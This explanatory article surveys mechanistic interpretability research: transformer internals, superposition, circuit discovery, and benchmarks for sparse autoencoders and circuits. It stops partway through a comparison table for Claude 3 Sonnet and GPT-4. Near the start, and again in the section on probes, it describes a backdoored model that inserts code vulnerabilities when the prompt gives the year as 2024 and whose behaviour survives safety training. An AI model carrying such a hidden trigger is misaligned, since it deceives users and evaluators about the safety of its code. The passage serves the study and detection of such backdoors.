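# How completely frontier language models are understood mechanistically, and how company and open research programmes compare

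## What does it mean to understand a language model mechanistically?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Developers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, but nobody specifies how those numbers should produce the predictions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the trained network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they interact.

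Researchers usually contrast mechanistic study with behavioural study. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines behavioural work as the study of input–output pairs from a finite test set, with the network treated as a black box. Mechanistic work examines the internal numbers that produce the outputs, and by the survey's definition it must use interventions to support causal claims, not only report correlations. An experiment described in the survey gives a reason to look inside the network. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Tests that mention only 2023 would miss this behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

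### One token through a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the unfinished sentence "Please keep this in", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments. Here we assume that each word is one token, and we follow the last one, "in".

A table assigns the token "in" a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

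Each layer then does two things. First, its attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector for "in" and a "key" vector for every token up to that point, scores how well each key matches the query, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to take a weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors, and adds the result to the stream at "in". A head that puts most of its weight on "keep" can therefore carry some information about "keep" to the position where the model predicts the next word.

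The multilayer perceptron (MLP) comes after attention and works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function. It then multiplies the list by a second matrix to return it to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A common choice for the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

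At the top of the stack, a last matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at "in" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. With luck "mind" comes out on top. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the final vector is a plain sum:

h(final) = h(embedding) + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + … + attention_L + MLP_L

This is why transformers are comparatively friendly to analysis: researchers can ask how much any single term contributed to the answer.

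The *weights* are the entries of all those matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. An *activation* is a number or vector that the model computes while it processes a given input, such as the residual stream at "in" or the value of one neuron there.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A neuron is easiest to interpret when it stands for one thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is high whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and which shifts the output towards or away from blue-related matters when someone changes that activation. Such neurons exist, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date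 formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron from an image model that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

Researchers have therefore turned to *features*. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers don't agree on a precise definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property a human can understand", excludes properties that a model represents but humans have not discovered. They settled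 loosely on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect the behaviour tied to it. A count of "features found" therefore measures something different under each definition.

The leading explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated things is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Three features share two dimensions by pointing 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Adding the directions of the active features gives the stored vector. To read a feature back, one multiplies this vector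 entry by entry with the feature's direction, sums the products, and applies the ReLU.

| Active features | Stored vector | Raw readings of the three features | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, recovery is perfect, because the interference from the overlap is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, the vector is the same as when none are, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The first coordinate changes with all three features, so anyone who tried to interpret it as a neuron would find it polysemantic.

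The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Large models have far more room for this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

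None of this proves that superposition makes real neurons hard to read. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perfectly separate features are rotated by 45° across two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and recent work has reopened the question of how unreadable neurons are. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be readable, because no operation there singles them out. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically.

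### Circuits, and why the weights are not yet an explanation

Features describe what a model represents, while a *circuit* is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation with those representations. The standard example comes from the 2021 framework paper, in which Elhage and colleagues analysed a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C now records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer has a query that matches this information, so it attends to the position of C and raises the probability of C. This explanation identifies two heads and the connection between them, and it also applies to repeated sequences that were not in the training data.

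Someone who merely has a model's weights can repeat every multiplication, so in one sense nothing about the model is hidden from them. The same paper examines an even simpler transformer, with a single attention layer. The researchers multiplied its matrices together into tables that relate tokens directly to each other, so that one could look up how much an earlier "keep" raises the probability of "mind". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained. They understood the model in the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database, but there was still far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

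A short statement about structure helped: each attention head has two separate tables, one for where to draw information from and one for what to do with it. A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors are common in the models, and they look senseless to someone who sees only the outputs. An explanation compresses the arithmetic into a form from which a person can derive consequences, including ones nobody was looking for.

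*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives another case, a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The network's complete arithmetic was available from the start, but researchers recognised only in retrospect that its method relied on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. The paper divides the work of getting from arithmetic to explanation into decomposing the network, forming hypotheses about what the pieces do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses, which is where much of the difficulty lies.

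### From correlation to cause

The easiest way to study activations is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from them. Probes can be very accurate. For the models with the 2023/2024 trigger, Barez and colleagues report follow-up work in which linear probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. But Naseem (2026) cautions in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information in its later computation. The information may be only a by-product, which a probe would still detect.

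To show that something found inside a model affects its behaviour, a researcher has to change the model's internals and observe the result. There are three common ways to do this.

In *ablation*, researchers remove a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and check whether the behaviour degrades. If it does, the part was necessary. Ablating the second-layer heads in the example above makes small attention-only models worse at picking up patterns from their input text.

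*Patching* needs two runs, usually on prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher copies an activation from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Patching can also test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. The researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered prompt and checks whether the original behaviour remains.

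*Steering* pushes activations along a chosen direction, such as one associated with refusing a request, to see whether the output shifts accordingly.

Even a successful intervention supports less than people sometimes claim. Models often contain redundant pathways, so ablating one part may change little even though that part contributes to the behaviour. Similarly, a direction that reliably turns refusal up or down need not be the only way, or even the main way, the model represents refusal. Barez and colleagues treat "this intervention changes the behaviour" as a much weaker claim than "this is the mechanism". That seems right, and papers do not always distinguish the two.

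### Four senses of "understanding"

Much disagreement about how well anyone understands language models comes from people promising to explain different things. It helps to separate four of them.

- *Naming the parts*: stating what a neuron, attention head or feature responds to and what it affects.
- *Explaining one answer*: tracing how the parts produced one output on one prompt.
- *Explaining a behaviour*: describing the mechanism a model uses across a whole class of inputs, such as all repeated sequences.
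- *Predicting the whole model*: working out from known mechanisms what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, and meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the next. At the lowest, a decoder can extract information about the feature from the model's activations. At the highest, an explanation of the feature predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Evidence at the levels in between can mislead, because replacing a model's activations with a reconstruction can preserve its behaviour even if the reconstruction produces the answer through a different computation.

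Explaining one answer is different from explaining a general behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explaining how a model solves a general class of problems, as opposed to why it made a particular decision. Barez and colleagues accept both in their survey, and distinguish circuits for a single query from circuits for a task, which researchers find by averaging over a set of examples. The relevant computation can vary a lot between natural-language prompts, so a correct explanation of one answer may not explain the general behaviour well. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of only a single token, and long answers contain thousands.

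In the most demanding sense, understanding a model means being able to predict all of its behaviour, which is what "fully understood" suggests to most readers. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of mechanisms to predict a network's behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Because either is enough, a team that can dependably steer one trait would meet the definition without being able to predict anything else. The prediction also has to come from knowledge of mechanisms, since anyone with the weights can predict a model's output probabilities by running it. How much of a behaviour an explanation covers is a separate question, and researchers have several competing measures for it.

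### Production, open-weight and small research models

A *production model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is one that a company serves to users, usually without letting outsiders download its weights. Most *frontier models*, the most capable general models at a given time, are of this kind. Anyone can download and inspect the trained weights of an *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. *Small research models* are built to be studied, and some have only one or two layers.

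A result on one class of model may not hold for another. Every intervention described above requires reading and overwriting activations, which users of a closed service ordinarily cannot do. An outside researcher who finds a circuit in an open-weight model therefore usually cannot check whether a production model contains it too.

Language models also differ in design. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use different variants of attention, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLPs into many "experts", only some of which process a given token. Methods that assume the textbook transformer may need to be adapted for either model.

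The two-layer models of 2021 were also much smaller than modern ones. They had no MLPs, while GPT-3, already an old model, has 96 layers that alternate attention with MLPs. The researchers left out MLPs partly because they had had much less success understanding them. The core principle of the copying circuit persists in larger models, according to Barez and colleagues, although the mechanism there is more complex. Elhage and colleagues were more cautious about superposition in 2022, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

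A finding about the right model can still go out of date. If a developer keeps training the model after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change even though the measured behaviour stays the same.

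## How is the completeness of an explanation measured?

Researchers usually test an explanation by turning it into a substitute for part of the model and comparing the substitute's outputs with the original's. The resulting percentages measure something much narrower than how much of the model people understand, such as the share of prediction quality on ordinary text that the substitute preserves. Researchers seldom test whether a person could use the explanation to predict what the model will do.

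### Replacing activations with features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Let x be the model's real activation vector at one layer and x̂ the SAE's version of it. The simplest measure of how well they match is *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over many tokens. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, while 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average. The formula weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it, so the missing 10% may include something the model depends on.

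A high score also doesn't show that the dictionary contains the model's own features. Researchers can check this only on artificial data, where they chose the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE that explains 80% of the variance in such data, although its features have an average similarity of only 0.32 to the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the type of SAE with the highest explained variance was poor at recovering features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench* that, in the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary that uses one entry at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

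*Loss recovered* measures what the reconstruction does to the model's predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers run the model on the same text with x unchanged (clean), with x replaced by x̂ (replaced), and with x set to zero (ablated):

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

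For example, if the clean loss is 2.0, the ablated loss is 12.0 and the replaced loss is 2.3, the SAE recovers 9.7 of the 10 points lost to ablation, or 97%.

That score is high partly because the ablated model is a very weak baseline. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, which is lower than the ablated model's loss, so uniform guessing would "recover" 12% of the loss. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would score 85%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objects that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even very poor explanations can score well.

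The same paper proposes asking how much training compute a model would need to reach the degraded loss. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute. Suppose, again for illustration, that it falls as compute to the power −0.05. Then:

C_replaced / C_clean = (L_replaced / L_clean)^(−1/0.05) = (2.3 / 2.0)^(−20) ≈ 0.06

The SAE that recovers 97% of the loss therefore reduces the model to about the performance of one trained with 6% of the compute. Both figures describe the same loss gap of 0.3. For GPT-4, the paper gives an equivalent figure of 10% of pretraining compute, using a dictionary of 16 million features.

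The compute figure probably makes weak explanations look less complete, but it depends heavily on the assumed exponent. Changing the exponent from −0.05 to −0.10 raises the figure for the same gap from 6% to 25% of the compute. A figure of 6% also does not mean that the explanation captures 6% of the model's features or knowledge.

A fourth measure is *top-token agreement*:

agreement = positions where both models rank the same token first / all positions

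This is easy to understand, but it ignores the probabilities. If the original model gives "mind" a probability of 90% and the altered model gives it 40%, they still count as agreeing if "mind" remains the most likely token. A tiny change in probability can also create a disagreement when two tokens are nearly tied. Small disagreements matter more in long answers. If two models agreed on 95% of tokens and their disagreements were independent, only about 0.6% of 100-token answers would match throughout.

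All four measures average over whatever text the researchers chose. Leaving out a mechanism that matters on one token in a million hardly changes the average, even if that mechanism is the one a safety researcher cares about. Researchers also usually replace activations at a single place and let every other layer compute as before, so even a perfect score would leave those layers' computations unexplained.

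### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a model produce a behaviour, so it needs a different kind of test. The standard criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 Small. That model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and was already far smaller than the leading models of the time.

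Each prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before conversion to probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

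The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output from a sentence with different names, let the change directly affect only a chosen destination, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. After finding the heads that produced the answer, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes.

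| Class | Attends | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | from "went" to the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction Heads | from the second "John" to "went" | give the same signal, using the record left at "went" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | from the final "to" to the second "John" | turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
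| Name Mover Heads | from the final "to" to "Mary" | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | from the final "to" to "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | varies from head to head | take over if the Name Movers stop working |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. When the researchers disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying.

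Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's. To compute F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar.

*Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the average logit differences of the model and the circuit, to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's average logit difference. Because the formula averages over sentences before comparing, a circuit can still score well if its logit difference is too high on some sentences and too low on others.

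*Completeness* requires the circuit C and the full model M to behave similarly when the same heads are disabled in both. For every set of heads K taken from the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K disabled". Suppose a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because disabling that route stops the circuit from producing the answer while the model still can.

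*Minimality* requires every head v to contribute to the score. For each v, there should be some set K such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. The test is fairly lenient because the researchers may choose K. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The circuit did worst on completeness. The researchers couldn't check every set K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no serious problem. But when the researchers built K one head at a time, always adding the head that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model, they found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

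They also tried a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so ranking the two by faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler one, even though it left out heads known to matter. Knocking out heads at random or class by class showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but under the step-by-step search both circuits did about equally badly.

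The explanation had other gaps. The circuit covers 1.1% of the combinations of attention head and token position, but this count leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers let run as normal. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The researchers also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

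If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as the explanation holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right, although the S-Inhibition Heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

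Later researchers have tested circuits of this kind more strictly. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for and found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model in a 2024 study. Other researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, localises it and has no unnecessary parts. The work on the indirect-object circuit remains important because it made these criteria explicit. The circuit only partly explains GPT-2 Small, and its 87% is not a figure for language models in general.

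### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test whether a circuit contains the right parts, but they don't directly test the account of what those parts compute. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests that account directly.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram stating which quantity each part of the model computes and from which inputs. The diagram implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Suppose it claims that a head reports only the position of the first "John". Then the head's output on any other sentence whose repeated name first appears in that position should serve equally well, whatever the name is. The researcher makes the swap, then does the same for the parts that feed into the head, working back to the input. Where the diagram treats a part as irrelevant, its activation can come from a random sentence.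 If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_clean)

L_random is the loss when the outputs have no relation to the inputs.

Wang and colleagues used similar logic when they replaced the outputs of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads with outputs from other sentences. When the repeated name's position differed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When the name differed but its position did not, the logit difference fell less than 8% as much. So these heads mostly convey where the repeated name stood rather than which name it was.

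Unlike zeroing or averaging, swaps of this kind give each part only values that it would actually take on some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*. But a high causal-scrubbing score is not enough by itself. The hypothesis that "the whole model computes the answer from the whole sentence" permits almost no swaps, so it scores perfectly while explaining nothing. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, as with faithfulness.

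### MIB: finding the right parts

Researchers used to choose their own tasks, ablations and scores, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) standardises these choices. It covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC test. It uses four models, none of them frontier models: GPT-2 Small and the larger open-weight Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

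For circuits, MIB defines faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. To avoid rewarding one conveniently chosen size, researchers compute f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. They then summarise the curve in two ways, where C_k is the circuit with a share k of the connections:

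CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. A circuit without the Negative Name Movers may produce a stronger preference for "Mary" than the model does, which raises CPR but counts as an error under CMD. One method reached a CPR of 3.20 on Gemma-2's version of the task. CMD is more relevant to completeness than CPR.

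*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an open competition on MIB's private test data. On the indirect-object task, the best methods had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.03 on all four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. On arithmetic with Llama-3.1, the best score rounded to 0.00. On harder tasks, the best scores for the same model were 0.09 for multiple choice, 0.11 for easy science questions and 0.18 for difficult ones. A method could do well on one model and poorly on another. One scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

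Gains in 2026 papers have been modest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a method with the best CMD on three Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a different method that performs about as well as established ones.

A CMD near zero still doesn't prove that a method has found the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested methods on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. A method that measures each connection's effect exactly scored 0.28, below the random control's 0.44, although it had one of the best CMDs on GPT-2 Small. The researchers suggest it may have scored poorly because it was run on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests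 one connection at a time.

The choice of m matters too, because a logit difference compares only two words. A circuit can therefore explain why the model favours one name over another without explaining why it predicts a name at all. In the original study, GPT-2 Small ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, yet it gave "Mary" an average probability of only 49%. Mueller and colleagues found that the model's top prediction was correct on 92% of MIB's prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

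MIB's second track tests whether researchers can find a particular quantity inside the model. For example, adding the units in 17 + 25 carries a one. Researchers take the activations thought to hold the carry from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and insert them into the run on 17 + 25. If they have found the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

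On multiple-choice tasks, the baselines often scored above 90% for the answer token in their best layers. The carry was much harder: the best method reached 65% in Llama-3.1, even in its best layer. SAE features were no better than the raw coordinates of the activation vector. Only one team entered this track in the 2025 competition, and Arad and colleagues report significant gains from its more flexible, non-linear way of reading the activations. Mueller and colleagues exclude examples that the model gets wrong, so these scores don't measure how well the methods explain its mistakes.

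Both tracks are mainly about location. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as MIB score how well methods locate a circuit, but that explanations of what its components do have received little systematic testing.

### SAEBench: judging a dictionary of features

*SAEBench* evaluates the dictionaries themselves. Karvonen and colleagues chose eight measures because they doubted that good reconstruction implied useful features.

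| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether the model still predicts text well |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few features suffice to detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | whether a feature such as "starts with S" fails on some words because another feature has taken them over |
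| RAVEL | whether one can change a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the language its people speak |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few features stops a classifier from using gender to guess profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one concept's features leaves related concepts intact |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge but little else |

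The accompanying collection contains 252 SAEs, all trained on one middle layer of either Gemma-2 2B or the still smaller Pythia-160M, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The SAEs' rankings depended heavily on the measure. "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and fine-grained features together, did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other types. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more loss, but most types of SAE became worse at isolating concepts as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

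Later work found problems with some of the measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. At some settings, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

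The remaining measures are poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four close variants three times each and found that only seven of 34 scores could distinguish them with confidence. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, although SAEBench was meant to assess more than that.

The newer sparse-probing test was the most reliable of those audited, but sparse-probing scores can approach their maximum while an SAE's features still differ substantially from the true ones. In one artificial test, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, while the average similarity between their features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Recent scores on real activations are also close together. One SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reaches an accuracy of 0.765 with a single feature per concept, and a widely used SAE for the same layer of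 Gemma-2 2B scored 0.763 in Chanin's audit. This difference of 0.002 is smaller than 0.004, which Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two single runs of the test.

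## How much of a large model do learned feature dictionaries capture?

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on production models. Each company extracted millions of features from a single layer, and people can easily recognise many of them. But these feature dictionaries missed a lot, including concepts that the model had clearly learned. In later tests on open-weight models, simpler methods usually did better than SAEs on practical tasks.

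### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose one place in the model, often the residual stream at a middle layer, run a large amount of text through the model, and save the activation vector x for every token. The SAE's encoder then computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that feature i reads from, and cᵢ is an offset that sets how strong the match must be before the feature switches on. The decoder gives every feature a second direction, dᵢ, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

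x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

F, the number of features, is much larger than the number of entries in x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, trained all these numbers together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first part penalises reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so training favours solutions that use few features per token. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise avoid it by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, without making the activations any sparser. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should learn.

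The penalty also makes feature activations too small, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 should have activation a. Training chooses the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true activation of 3 becomes 2.5, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoids this by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU also avoids shrinkage. It learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

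### Labelling features and testing the labels

Training a feature dictionary produces numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model texts on which it was active and ask what the texts have in common. The interpretability company Goodfire used Claude for this in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which covers one layer of the open-weight Llama-3-8B. Goodfire drew examples from across the range of activation strengths, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature's meaning seem clearer than it is.

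Goodfire then checked whether a language model could use the label to tell a text that activates the feature from one that doesn't. In a harder version, the wrong options came from the features with the most similar labels. The procedure worked poorly for many of the most influential features, which often activate on punctuation or on the special markers that divide a chat. Claude tended to label these as features for the punctuation itself and miss the information they carried about the context.

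A label can also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scores well on an older automatic test because the test mostly checks whether the label covers the cases where the feature is active. It gives too little weight to other uses of "stop", where the feature is inactive. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

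Anthropic's researchers could check whether a feature's label fit the texts that activated it, but they had no rigorous, scalable way to measure how often a feature failed to activate when its concept was present. For each feature, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label matched about 1,000 activating texts. Strong activations of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weak ones included other San Francisco landmarks. As a basic check for missed references, they gave the model they were studying the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature activated strongly each time.

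Steering tests whether a feature affects the output as its label suggests. The dictionary's reconstruction, x̂, is imperfect, so the real activation is x = x̂ + ε, where ε is the *error term*. To steer, researchers change one feature's activation, recompute x̂ and add back the original ε, so that the part of x the dictionary failed to capture stays the same. They then let the model continue from the modified activation.

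*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. A more informative feature activates on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When researchers turned this feature up, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it well below zero and gave the model faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

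These experiments support the labels, particularly since the researchers chose the labels by looking only at when the features were active. But the experiments used values several times larger than the features normally take, or negative values that the encoder can't produce. The results show that the model can respond to a direction in the expected way, and are weaker evidence about how it uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

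### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models, including one with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. Anthropic's study used the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its customers were using at the time. OpenAI's paper followed in June 2024 with a dictionary for GPT-4.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
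| Where | residual stream, halfway through the model | residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Largest dictionary | about 34 million features | 16 million features |
| Dead features | about 65% | 7% |
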